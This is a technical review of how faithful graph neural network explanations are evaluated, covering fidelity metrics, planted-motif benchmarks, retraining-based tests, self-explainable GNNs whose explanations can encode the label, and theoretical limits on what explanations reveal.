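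No set of changes is a neutral default. Azzolin and colleagues suggest choosing the changes to suit the application, with a wide range where the stakes are high or someone may tamper with the input, and only deletions where just small disturbances are expected. For a road network, deletions are enough if roads can close but never get faster. If a new motorway could cut the travel time between s and b, the test has to include lower weights. An explanation that is perfectly sufficient under a wide set of changes is also perfectly sufficient under any narrower set within it, so the wide test is safer.

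### Padding an explanation with irrelevant edges

Necessity tests should catch explanations that contain too much, but the common ones don't. In the earlier example of a one-layer network on a long line of nodes, the prediction at the end node can depend only on the first edge. Fid+ gives the same score to an explanation with just that edge and to one with that edge plus 99 irrelevant ones. It deletes the whole explanation, so the end node loses its only connection and the network makes the same prediction in both cases.

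RFid+ has the same problem for a slightly different reason. If it deletes each edge with a probability of 30%, the one relevant edge disappears in 30% of the draws, no matter how many other edges are in the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues proved that neither score depends on the number of irrelevant edges, and nor does the probability of necessity (PN), which measures how often the predicted class changes.

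Azzolin and colleagues correct this by deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation. With one deletion per draw, the test removes the relevant edge every time from the one-edge explanation but only 1% of the time from the padded one, so padding lowers the score. The number of deletions must not grow with the explanation, or padding will again go unpenalized. It shouldn't depend on the size of the input graph either. Suppose an explanation has two edges, one of them relevant, and the test deletes a number of edges equal to 10% of those in the graph. In a graph of 10 edges, it deletes one edge from the explanation, which is the relevant one half the time. In a graph of 20 edges, it deletes both. Azzolin and colleagues therefore set the number from the average graph size in the dataset.

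They compared the two measures on GSAT's explanations for Motif2, first keeping the top 30% of edges and then the top 90%. RFid+ was 18 for the small explanations and 21 for the large ones, so tripling their size slightly improved the score. The corrected measure fell from 54 to 34. (Only the direction is comparable, because the two measures have different scales.)

Sufficiency scores do not detect unnecessary nodes or edges in an explanation. An explanation that includes the whole graph has a Fid− of exactly 0, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their robust scores do not fix this. This is another reason to compare only explanations of equal size, as *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) does.

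### Unfamiliar graphs

In all these scores, a changed prediction counts as evidence that the deleted edges mattered. But the prediction may change because the network was not trained on graphs like the one that remains, which is called the out-of-distribution problem. In MUTAG, the standard explanation for a mutagenic molecule is an NO2 group, which has three atoms, while molecules in the version Amara and colleagues use average 30 atoms. No training molecule consisted of an NO2 group alone, so there is little reason to trust the network's output on one.

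Amara and colleagues looked at the vectors that a trained network computed for toxic molecules and for the fragments that explained them. The fragments lay closer to non-toxic molecules, and the network classified them as non-toxic. Under Fid−, that would count as a failure of the explanation, even if the network relied on exactly those fragments in the full molecules. Fid+ can err in the opposite direction and give irrelevant edges a good score, because deleting them may leave a graph strange enough to change the prediction.

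They then scored three artificial explanations. "Truth" marked the edges that supposedly determined the class, "Inverse" marked all the other edges, and "Random" marked edges by chance. On a set of graphs made from images of handwritten zeros and ones, Inverse had by far the best faithfulness score. On BA-2Motifs, where each graph contains either a house shape or a five-node cycle, Random scored best. These results could arise because the inputs were unfamiliar to the networks or because the networks don't use the supposedly correct edges, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

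RFid− and RFid+ were designed to reduce the problem by keeping the altered graph close to the original. To test them, Zheng and colleagues made known motifs steadily worse as explanations by removing correct edges and adding wrong ones. A good necessity score should fall as the errors increase, giving a correlation of −1. For one type of GNN on MUTAG, the correlation was −0.19 for Fid+ and −1.00 for RFid+. On Tree-Cycles, where cycles hang from a large tree, the correlations were +0.23 and −0.99 respectively. For one combination of network and dataset, every fidelity score, old and new, ranked the explanations backwards, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that the network had generalised poorly.

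When samples stay close to the original graph, many of them don't test the explanation. With α₁ at 0.1, a random draw leaves both bonds of an NO2 group untouched 81% of the time, so most draws don't show whether the group matters. Zheng and colleagues took 50 samples for each measurement. On Motif2, Azzolin and colleagues instead replaced the explanation's complement with one from another graph. This keeps the resulting graph at a realistic size, although the new edges that join the two parts are random.

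### Retraining the network on the reduced graphs

GInX-Eval, the procedure that Amara and colleagues introduced, deals with unfamiliar graphs by making them familiar. It runs the explainer on every graph in the training and test sets and ranks the edges by importance. It then deletes the top 10% from every graph, fine-tunes the network on the reduced training graphs and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. It repeats this at 20%, 30% and so on. The score at each level t is:

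GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy after deleting the top fraction t and fine-tuning

A higher score means the deleted edges carried more information that the network could not replace. Amara and colleagues checked this on artificial graphs whose class depends on whether they contain houses or grids. When they deleted the irrelevant edges first, accuracy fell without fine-tuning but stayed level with it. Accuracy with fine-tuning fell sharply once they had deleted 10% of the edges in the Truth ranking.

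GInX-Eval needs about ten rounds of fine-tuning for each explainer. On MUTAG, one round took Amara and colleagues 67 seconds with the faster of their two networks, so a full run takes about 11 minutes, and they repeated each run with five random seeds. Generating the explanations can take far longer. Yuan and colleagues measured 16.2 seconds per molecule for GNNExplainer, and at that rate explaining all 2,951 molecules would take about 13 hours. Amara and colleagues recommend GInX-Eval for validating other metrics and datasets, not for routine use.

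Fine-tuning also changes what the test measures. The chemist wanted to know which bonds the original network used, but the fine-tuned network may have learned to use other evidence. Suppose the original network used only NO2 groups, and some other fragment nearly always occurs alongside them. Once the NO2 groups are removed, the fine-tuned network can use that fragment instead. Its accuracy then stays high, so a perfectly faithful explanation gets a low score. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that correlated edges can hide a drop in accuracy. They found that deleting half the edges of the MUTAG molecules at random lowered accuracy only from about 91% to 85%. On every dataset except one, deleting random edges lowered accuracy about as much as deleting the supposedly correct ones.

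GInX-Eval is therefore better at showing whether a set of edges carries information about the class than whether a particular network relied on those edges. It also gives one score for a whole dataset, so the chemist can't use it to check whether the explanation of this molecule is faithful.

### Scoring against a planted motif

Many researchers avoid deletions by using graphs where the correct explanation seems to be known. BA-Shapes, for example, attaches 80 five-node houses to a random graph of 300 nodes, and the GNN classifies each node as the top, shoulder or bottom of a house or as outside one. The benchmark treats the house as the correct explanation and scores an explainer by how much of the house it recovers. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) relies mainly on agreement with known explanations, partly because fidelity scores can favour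 redundant ones.

Agreement with a planted motif measures plausibility, but it measures faithfulness only if the network uses the whole motif and nothing else. Faber and colleagues (2021) argued in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that this condition often fails. Their reasons include bias terms, redundant evidence, trivial explanations and weak models.

A bias term is a constant that a network adds to a class's score regardless of the input. In BA-2Motifs, a network could detect houses and, because of its bias terms, output "cycle" whenever it doesn't detect one. No edge in a cycle graph would then count as evidence for "cycle", but the benchmark would still score the explainer on whether it marks the five edges of the cycle.

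When evidence is redundant, the network needs only part of the structure the designers planted. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, gave a trained network pieces of the BA-Shapes house and asked it to classify a shoulder node. The triangle or the square alone led to the correct class about as reliably as the whole house. An explainer that returned only the square might be describing the network accurately, but it would score lower for omitting the roof. Redundancy also makes fidelity scores misleading. If a molecule has two NO2 groups and either is enough for the prediction, deleting one changes nothing, so an explanation that marks one group gets a Fid+ near zero.

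Some planted explanations are trivial to find because the motif usually surrounds the node whose class the network predicts. A method that marks the nearest edges will recover much of the motif without using the network. Himmelhuber and colleagues also compared the house with two explanations that need no explainer, the node's entire receptive field and the node alone. They measured the entropy of the network's prediction, where lower means more certain. For shoulder nodes, the entropy was 0.96 with the house and 0.93 with the entire receptive field. For top nodes, it was 1.21 with the house and 1.25 with the node alone.

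A weak model may not have learned the motif. Amara and colleagues trained two types of GNN, and one reached only 43% accuracy on BA-2Motifs, which is worse than guessing between the two classes, so they excluded it from their analysis of that dataset. An explainer that highlighted exactly the house motif when explaining that network would get a perfect score, even though its explanation could hardly be faithful.

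How benchmarks count matches can add to the problem. A common score is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the motif. Most edges are outside the motif, and most of those are easy to rank low, so the score can be high even when many of the top-ranked edges are wrong. Himmelhuber and colleagues found that GNNExplainer scored 0.98 on shoulder nodes by this measure, but only 0.51 on a measure based on the share of marked edges that are correct. They also object to fixing an explanation's size at the known size of the motif, because this gives the explainer part of the answer.

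Comparison with planted motifs still has some value. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) found that, on three datasets including BA-Shapes, scores for necessity and sufficiency ranked explainers much as agreement with known motifs did. We would expect this if the networks had learned to use the motifs, but whether they have must be checked for each network. Himmelhuber and colleagues propose checking this by running the trained network on several candidate motifs around a node and taking the one with the most certain correct prediction as the ground truth for that network. But each candidate is a small cut-out graph, so the out-of-distribution problem applies to this check too.

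## Evaluations that exposed unfaithful explanations

An explainer that runs after training has to infer which edges the network used and can get this wrong. A self-explainable GNN can also give an unfaithful explanation, even though its classifier receives only the subgraph that its extractor selected. The extractor receives the whole graph and can encode the answer for the classifier in its choice of subgraph. Researchers have found both kinds of failure, as well as settings in which explanations passed the evaluations.

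### Eight explainers on graphs with known motifs

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, compared eight explainers that run after training, including GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX and four gradient-based methods. They wrote ShapeGGen, which generates artificial graphs with known motifs and is designed to avoid the usual problems with planted motifs, such as redundant evidence. They released it with several real datasets in a library called GraphXAI. Every explainer had to select the top 25% of nodes, edges or features.

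Their faithfulness score puts Unf, the sufficiency score based on KL divergence, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst):

GEF = 1 − exp(−Unf)

When the correct explanation was large (a house motif), the eight explainers scored an average of 0.7476. If a network gives a class a probability of 100% on the full graph, a score of 0.75 means that probability falls to 25% on the explanation alone.

The explainers did much better on smaller motifs. With a triangle as the correct explanation, unfaithfulness was 60% lower, or about 0.30. Part of the gap may come from the fixed cutoff, since a limit of 25% is more likely to cut off part of a house than part of a triangle. The explainers also did better when connected nodes tended to be similar rather than different, and better on artificial graphs than on real ones.

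No method did well on every measure. SubgraphX was the best on average. Its explanations were 65% less unfaithful than those of the other methods and about two and a half times as accurate when compared with the known motifs. PGExplainer's explanations changed least when Agarwal and colleagues made tiny changes to the input. Explanations made of node features were close to useless, since even the most faithful method beat a random selection by only 0.001.

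In one test, they generated graphs in which the correct label depended on a protected attribute, flipped that attribute, and ran the explainers again. Most of the explainers gave much the same explanation as before, which matters to anyone who hopes to use one to detect discrimination.

*GNNX-BENCH* removed the explanations of seven explainers from the graphs in six datasets and trained new networks on what was left. Accuracy stayed high even without the edges that the explainers had marked as most important. Networks trained only on explanations with few edges did not always reach the original accuracy. These results mean that the marked edges were rarely the only evidence for the class, but as with GInX-Eval, they don't prove that the explanations were unfaithful.

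### Checking PGExplainer's advantage

Luo and colleagues reported that PGExplainer explained node classifications up to 13.0% more accurately than earlier methods, and graph classifications up to 24.7% more accurately. They attributed its advantage over GNNExplainer to learning from many instances together.

In a copy of the *PGExplainer* code repository, Lustrewilkin lists two reports by other groups that tried to reproduce these results, along with a third reimplementation, and notes that one of the reports used different GNNs from the original code. An explainer's score depends on the network it explains, so a lower score in a replication could mean either that PGExplainer is weaker than Luo and colleagues thought or that the new network relied less on the planted motif. A replication would have to run both explainers on the original trained weights to distinguish these possibilities.

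The accuracy gains also measure only plausibility. In Yuan and colleagues' deletion test on molecules, the two explainers were practically level.

### GNNExplainer on random graphs

*Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task* (Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov, 2026) tested GNNExplainer on a problem that network theorists understand well, telling Erdős–Rényi (ER) graphs from Barabási–Albert (BA) graphs. An ER graph places its edges at random, so most nodes have a similar degree, or number of neighbours. A BA graph grows one node at a time, and new nodes are more likely to attach to well-connected ones, which creates a few large hubs. The two types differ mainly in how their node degrees are distributed.

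They generated graphs of 300 nodes and gave each node four features:

- its degree
- the average degree of its neighbours
- its clustering coefficient, which is the share of possible links between its neighbours that exist
- its core number, which is the largest k for which the node belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least k neighbours

They then trained three types of GNN, with one to four layers each, to tell ER graphs from BA graphs. The graph convolutional network (GCN) combines neighbours with fixed weights, the graph attention network (GAT) learns those weights, and the graph isomorphism network (GIN) sums the neighbours and applies a small neural network. All of them reached 100% accuracy. GNNExplainer's feature mask then gave each feature an importance between 0 and 1.

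In most of the GCN and GAT networks, degree was no more important than the neighbours' average degree or the core number. The importance ranking changed with the type of GNN and the number of layers, and also when Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov changed the size of the node vectors or just the random seed. Only the clustering coefficient behaved as theory predicts. It had low importance throughout, because both kinds of graph have little clustering.

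The results were less stable on a harder task. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov took four real networks (internet links, US airports, human protein interactions and a web of trust between users of encryption software) and made 100 randomised copies of each at three levels. The first level preserved only the numbers of nodes and edges, the second also preserved every node's degree, and the third also preserved how often nodes of given degrees are linked. The GNNs again told the levels apart perfectly. The importances varied more with the number of layers than in the earlier task, and the clustering coefficient sometimes ranked above degree. But the importances were similar across the four networks, even though the networks have very different structures.

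The mismatch with theory is weaker evidence against GNNExplainer than it may seem, because theory describes how the graphs differ, while a network can use any feature that separates them. In a BA graph built the standard way with three links per new node, practically every node has a core number of 3, whereas core numbers in an ER graph vary. A network could therefore classify these graphs perfectly from core numbers alone, and an explanation that ranked core number first would then be faithful.

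The effect of the random seed is harder to dismiss, but Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge that it has two possible causes. A new seed may produce a network that relies on different features, or it may lead GNNExplainer's search to a different answer. Repeated runs on one fixed network isolate the second cause, and those in *GNNX-BENCH* suggest that it accounts for at least some of the variation. In either case, one importance ranking is weak evidence of what distinguishes the two classes of graph in general.

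### Four explainers on breast-cancer data

Biologists often want to know which genes a network relied on, hoping to learn about a disease. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues, 2026) compared GNNExplainer with saliency, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for this purpose. Saliency is the gradient of the output with respect to each node's input. Integrated gradients adds up such gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. LRP divides the output among the nodes, working backward one layer at a time.

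They began with artificial data and four kinds of planted signal. In the "needle" task, the class depended on a single node, and every method ranked that node in its top five. Saliency ranked it first every time, GNNExplainer 90% of the time, and the other two 70% of the time. The other tasks spread the signal over a hub and its neighbours, a connected pathway, or a cascade in which the signal grows from root to leaf. The table gives the average share of total importance that each method assigned to the correct nodes:

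| Planted signal | Saliency | Integrated gradients | LRP | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Pathway | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Cascade | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.49 |

The GNNs had perfect test accuracy on all four tasks, so the differences can't be due to weak models. GNNExplainer's top-ranked nodes in the hub and pathway tasks were always correct, but it spread the remaining importance widely. Higgins and colleagues suggest that it is better at finding a subset that preserves the prediction than at finding the full pathway. GNNExplainer is designed to find such a subset, although it scores poorly here.

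For the real data, they used gene activity from 1,222 samples in a breast-cancer dataset and a database of protein associations. Each gene was a node, and a GCN learned to classify the samples with a balanced accuracy of 89.7%. They then measured how strongly each explainer concentrated importance around TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC, four genes with well-known roles in cancer. This enrichment ratio was between 4.4 and 11.2 for integrated gradients, about 2 for saliency, between 1.6 and 2.9 for LRP, and below 0.3 for GNNExplainer. Around BRCA1, GNNExplainer's average importance rose from 0.005 one step away to 0.066 four steps away, while that of integrated gradients fell from 0.047 to 0.0001.

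Higgins and colleagues also calculated the probability that a gene from one of these neighbourhoods ranks above a gene from elsewhere, which would be 0.5 for a random ranking. The methods rank in a different order on this measure. Saliency scored about 0.6, LRP and GNNExplainer about 0.4, and integrated gradients about 0.3. Integrated gradients evidently gives very high importance to a few genes near the hub and ranks most of their neighbours below the typical gene.

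Combining the explainers into a consensus score placed all four genes near the top of the whole network. But both this result and the enrichment ratios measure plausibility. A tumour changes the activity of many genes, so the GNN may have classified the samples without relying much on these four neighbourhoods. In that case, GNNExplainer's low ratios could be right. The artificial tasks provide better evidence about the explainers because the signal exists only where the researchers put it. Higgins and colleagues treat the genes their method highlights as hypotheses for further testing.

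### Explanations that encode the label

Self-explainable GNNs avoid some of these difficulties because nobody has to reconstruct the classifier's input afterwards. But Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* that such a network can give the right answer with an explanation unrelated to how it reached that answer.

Their main example is a dataset called RBGV, after the colours of its nodes. Each graph contains red and blue nodes, joined at random, and the task is to decide whether there are more blue nodes than red. Each graph also contains one green node and one violet node, with no edges. Since these two appear in every graph, they say nothing about the class. But consider the following network:

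- The extractor counts the red and blue nodes. It selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise.
- The classifier outputs "more blue" if it receives the violet node and "not more blue" if it receives the green one.

This network is always correct, but its explanations would lead a user to conclude that it bases its decisions on a violet or green node, when it actually compares the numbers of red and blue nodes. The extractor does the whole comparison and uses the selected node as a code for the answer.

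The usual training objectives don't discourage this. SMGNN, one of the self-explainable designs studied, is trained to classify correctly while keeping its explanations small and its node scores close to 0 or 1, much as GNNExplainer penalises its masks. Take a 22-node graph with 12 blue nodes, 8 red, one green and one violet. Marking all the red and blue nodes incurs a size penalty of 20/22, multiplied by a coefficient. Marking only the violet node reduces the fraction to 1/22, and the classification is just as good. GSAT, another design, penalises node scores for departing from a baseline r. A node at the baseline adds no penalty, and a fully marked node adds log(1/r). With r = 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 for marking one node and 13.9 for marking 20. Both objectives therefore favour the coded explanation over the faithful one.

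Theorem 1 in the paper generalises the example. It assumes that the graph completely determines the correct class, that the extractor marks each node as relevant or not and must mark at least one, and that each class is assigned its own node, with all of these nodes present in every graph. Under these assumptions, an extractor that selects the correct class's node, with a classifier that reads the class from that node, achieves the lowest possible expected loss. Azzolin and colleagues prove this for five designs: GSAT, SMGNN, LRI, CAL and GMT-lin. The proof for SMGNN follows the calculation above. The classification loss is zero, and no permitted explanation is smaller than one node.

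The assignment of nodes to classes is arbitrary. A second network could use green for "more blue" and violet for "not more blue" and achieve the same loss, so two equally good networks could give the same explanation for opposite predictions.

Real data can contain similar nodes, such as background pixels in pictures of digits or punctuation marks in sentences. Azzolin and colleagues also extend the argument to cases where no single node appears in every graph. But the theorem only establishes that a coded explanation can be optimal, so they ran experiments to test whether training leads to one.

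### Testing the metrics on explanations known to be unfaithful

Before looking for coded explanations in ordinary networks, Azzolin and colleagues tested whether existing metrics would detect them. They trained models to give such explanations and measured how often each metric rejected them. The models used the GSAT, SMGNN and DIR designs; DIR keeps a fixed share of the nodes. Sufficiency metrics rejected an explanation if any of up to 50 altered graphs changed the predicted class.

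They used four datasets. Besides RBGV and MUTAG, these were MNISTsp, which turns images of handwritten digits into graphs, and SST2P, which contains sentences labeled by sentiment, each with an added comma and full stop. The table gives the percentage of explanations that each sufficiency metric rejected, as a range over the three designs:

| | Fid− | RFid− | Suf | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 12–32 | 0–11 | 0–3 | 48–49 |
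| MNISTsp | 65–93 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 21–70 | 70–75 | 99 | 94–97 |
| SST2P | 8–51 | 4–14 | 7–14 | 49–62 |

The version of Suf used here replaces the explanation's complement with one from another graph. It rejected almost every bad explanation on MNISTsp and MUTAG but almost none on RBGV. Azzolin and colleagues propose a new metric, EST.

The RBGV example explains two of the failures. RFid− deletes edges, but the class depends only on the numbers of red and blue nodes, so deleting edges doesn't change the prediction. Fid− keeps only the explanation. If that is the green node, the extractor counts zero red and zero blue nodes. Because blue nodes don't outnumber red ones, it selects green again and the prediction doesn't change.

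Necessity metrics don't solve the problem either. A classifier that reads a code will change its output when the code changes, so the violet node can seem necessary. On MUTAG, the necessity metric Fid+ rejected only 4–5% of the explanations.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

EST stands for Extension Sufficiency Test. It considers every graph that contains the explanation R and is itself contained in the input G, and takes the largest change in the prediction:

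EST(R, G) = max over R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G of d( f(G), f(G′) )

Here f(G) is the prediction of the whole network, extractor and classifier together, and d measures change, as in Suf. EST differs from Suf in taking the worst case instead of an average, and in allowing the removal of nodes as well as edges.

In the graph with 12 blue and 8 red nodes, the explanation is the violet node. One of the graphs that EST checks keeps the violet node, all 8 red nodes and only 7 blue ones. Red nodes now outnumber blue ones, so the extractor selects green and the prediction flips. EST therefore rejects the explanation.

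Checking every such graph is impossible for all but the smallest inputs, so the test samples them, which helps explain why it caught only about half of the bad explanations on RBGV. Suppose each sample keeps each red or blue node with 50% probability. If the graph has 12 blue and 8 red nodes, the blue majority disappears in 25% of samples, so 50 samples are almost certain to expose the explanation. If it has 18 blue and 2 red nodes, the majority disappears in only 0.02% of samples, and the chance of exposing the explanation with 50 samples is about 1%. Azzolin and colleagues found that taking more samples raised EST's rejection ratio to about 65%, while the other metrics either didn't improve or levelled off at around 17%.

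A metric that rejected every explanation would get a perfect score on this benchmark, so a useful metric must also accept good explanations. Azzolin and colleagues report that EST accepted explanations containing all the relevant information, some of which Suf wrongly rejected. Suf's 99% on MUTAG is therefore less impressive.

EST can still reject a faithful explanation because of the out-of-distribution problem. Since it takes the maximum, one unfamiliar graph is enough to cause this. An auditor without access to the model or the training distribution cannot tell such a false alarm from a real failure. Azzolin and colleagues accept the risk because they consider it worse to approve an explanation that hides what the network used.

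Like the other sufficiency scores, EST also cannot detect redundant elements, and it is exactly 0 when the explanation is the entire input.

### Coded explanations in ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues then trained the same designs with their normal objectives, choosing settings that encouraged small explanations, and used EST to look for problems. The table shows the results for SMGNN and GSAT, in percent:

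| Dataset | Network | Test accuracy | Explanations rejected by EST |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 |
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 |

On RBGV, SMGNN classified 98.9% of the graphs correctly, but EST rejected 86.8% of its explanations. Because EST can raise false alarms, Azzolin and colleagues also inspected examples. They found explanations made of green and violet nodes, as in the theoretical example, although nobody had trained the network to produce them. On MNISTsp, SMGNN highlighted background pixels. On MUTAG, both designs marked individual atoms that reveal little about the class instead of meaningful chemical groups.

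The failure doesn't always occur. On MNISTsp, GSAT's explanations did pick out the digit, and EST rejected only 2.4% of them. On SST2P, SMGNN highlighted emotional words and had a rejection rate of 4.3%. GSAT's perfect result on the same dataset reflects the blind spot described above, because GSAT returned the whole sentence as its explanation. Users can't tell from a network's accuracy whether its explanations are faithful. On RBGV, the network whose explanations were mostly rejected had almost perfect accuracy.

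The older metrics were less dependable here too. On RBGV, Fid− rejected an average of 54% of SMGNN's explanations, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points between training runs, so an auditor who relied on it might have caught the problem in only some runs.

DIR is outside the scope of the theorem, but it can also produce unfaithful explanations. When Azzolin and colleagues allowed it to keep only 1% of the nodes on RBGV, it still reached 98.0% accuracy, and EST rejected 70% of its explanations. A faithful explanation of a colour count cannot fit into so few nodes, so the network has to encode the answer to be accurate. Strong pressure for small explanations can thus cause the failure it was supposed to prevent. When the pressure is weak, explanations fill up with edges that are irrelevant to the task, as *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*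 notes in its review of earlier work.

### Explanations that change on a second pass

A simple check on a self-explainable network is to feed its explanation back in as a new input. If the explanation contains the evidence for the prediction, the extractor should select the same edges again. Often it drops some or adds others, which is called self-inconsistency. On datasets with known motifs, the motif edges mostly kept their scores, while the scores of some other edges changed.

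*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises* attributes self-inconsistency directly to message passing. The extractor scores an edge using the vectors of the two nodes it joins, and those vectors depend on the surrounding edges. On the second pass, the surrounding edges carry the weights from the first explanation, so the node vectors change and the score can change too, even though the network's own weights are the same.

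This doesn't explain why some edges are stable. The paper's hypothesis is that the extractor learns during training to recognise certain edges from features that don't depend on their surroundings. Those that carry a positive signal always get high scores, and those that carry a negative signal always get low ones. The remaining edges carry no signal, so their scores depend on their surroundings.

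The researchers tested the idea with SMGNN on BA-2Motifs, the dataset of houses and cycles. They measured how much each edge's score and the scores of neighbouring edges changed on the second pass. With a weak penalty on explanation size, these changes were more closely correlated for irrelevant edges than for edges in the motif, as the hypothesis predicts. As the penalty increased, the motif edges also became sensitive to their surroundings. At the highest setting, their correlation could exceed that of the irrelevant edges, and accuracy fell from 95–97% to 81%, apparently because the network could no longer give high scores to all the edges it needed. These correlations are consistent with the hypothesis but don't identify the signals inside the network.

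The same instability can help to clean up an explanation. A procedure called Self-Denoising runs the extractor twice and lowers the score of every edge that changed:

new score = max( 0, (1 − η × change) × first score )

The user chooses η, the strength of the correction. Suppose an irrelevant edge scores 0.9 on the first pass and 0.5 on the second, while a relevant edge scores 0.8 both times. With η = 1, the irrelevant edge falls to 0.54 and the relevant edge stays at 0.8, so the relevant edge now ranks higher. Any η above about 0.28 would produce the same ranking. If η is too large, the new scores can alter the graph so much that the classifier's prediction changes.

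In tests on four self-explainable designs and four datasets, Self-Denoising improved plausibility, or agreement with the known explanations, in all 16 combinations, by up to 3.9 percentage points. It added only 4–6% to the computation, whereas comparing the explanations of five separately trained networks adds about 400%. Combining the two methods worked better than using the five-network method alone. Self-Denoising had a mixed effect on Fid−, where lower is better. For example, Fid− rose from 0.37% to 1.22% for a GAT on a dataset of mutagenic molecules.

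Self-consistency also cannot expose a coded explanation. If the RBGV extractor receives only the green node it selected before, it does not find more blue nodes than red, so it selects the green node again. The explanation is perfectly self-consistent but contains none of the red and blue nodes that decided the answer.

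## Why a faithful explanation can leave the algorithm unknown

An explanation can pass the usual tests without revealing which algorithm a network runs. For example, on the triangle with weights of 2 on s–a, 1 on a–b and 5 on s–b, the path from s through a to b passed the deletion tests for both sufficiency and necessity. This doesn't show that the network finds shortest paths, because the same explanation would be just as faithful to networks that do something else.

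### Three procedures with the same explanation

At least three procedures fit this evidence:

- **Shortest path** returns the length of the shortest route from s to b.
- **Most edges** takes the route with the most edges, without visiting any node twice, and returns its length.
- **Cheapest next edge** starts at s, always follows the cheapest edge to an unvisited node, and returns the total length when it reaches b.

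On the original triangle, all three go through a and return 3. If the path through a disappears, only the direct edge is left, and all three return 5. They differ on other weights:

| Weights (s–a, a–b, s–b) | Shortest path | Most edges | Cheapest next edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 5, path deleted | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 4, 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6, 1, 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

When a–b has a weight of 4, the direct edge is the shortest route, but "most edges" and "cheapest next edge" still go through a. When s–a has a weight of 6, only "most edges" goes through a. These two extra inputs therefore distinguish three procedures that the explanation could not distinguish.

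Deleting edges one at a time can distinguish "cheapest next edge" from the other two rules. If only a–b is missing, "cheapest next edge" moves to a and gets stuck there, while "shortest path" and "most edges" both return 5. But those two also return 5 when the test deletes s–a or both edges, so these deletions can't tell them apart.

Gradients can't distinguish the three procedures. Close to the original weights, each procedure adds the weights of s–a and a–b, so the output rises by 1 for every unit added to either weight, and small changes to the weight of s–b don't affect it. An explainer that relies only on the network's outputs near this input must give all three procedures the same scores.

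The marked path also leaves out the most important step of the shortest-path procedure. To output 3, the network has to compare the path's length of 3 with the direct edge's length of 5 and keep the smaller. This comparison is the minimum operation in Bellman–Ford, and it needs s–b, which the explanation excludes as irrelevant. As before, if s–b is lowered to 1, the marked path fails the sufficiency test for a shortest-path network, but it would pass for a "most edges" network, which doesn't make this comparison and still returns 3.

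*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for machine-learning models in general. It covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. For moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. The theorem doesn't cover GNNExplainer, because its masks don't have these two properties. The paper recommends defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, as with the extra triangles here.

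### When the only faithful explanation is the whole graph

The explanation of the triangle at least depends on what the network does, but for some GNNs a strictly faithful explanation doesn't depend even on that. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness*, Azzolin and colleagues prove this for injective networks, in which any change to the part of the graph that can reach an output changes that output.

To be injective, a network must not lose information when it combines messages. Adding the raw messages isn't enough, because 2, 2 and 5 have the same sum as 4 and 5. The network can avoid this by encoding the messages before adding them. If the messages are whole numbers and no node has more than nine neighbours, replacing each message x with 10 to the power x turns 2, 2 and 5 into 100 + 100 + 100,000 = 100,200. The two 2s and one 5 can be recovered from the digits of that sum. Navuluru and colleagues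 state that, more generally, a suitable encoding exists whenever the number of neighbours has a limit and the possible node states form a countable set. The layer must also combine the sum with the node's own vector without losing information. GIN follows this design.

In an injective network, every change inside the receptive field alters the output, and no change outside it can. A strictly sufficient explanation must therefore include the whole receptive field, and an explanation that covers exactly the receptive field passes both tests. The strictly faithful explanation is then everything within L steps of the node for a prediction about one node in an L-layer network, and the whole graph for a prediction about a whole graph.

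The strictly faithful explanation of an injective GNN's prediction is the whole input graph, whatever the network's weights. Suppose one such GNN predicts whether molecules are toxic and another predicts whether they dissolve in water. For any molecule, the explanation of both predictions is all of its atoms and bonds. A chemist could write down this explanation without running either network, so it doesn't show how they compute their predictions.

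The result depends on a strict standard of faithfulness. If removing a distant carbon atom lowers the probability of "toxic" from 95% to 94.9%, the strict test counts that atom as relevant, but a practical test would not. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be smaller and more informative if it only has to be faithful enough. The result also does not hold for measures that record only the predicted class, since a small change in probability may leave the class the same. It also assumes that the test never adds nodes or edges. If the test can add them, there may be no strictly faithful explanation, because it could always add a pattern typical of the other class.

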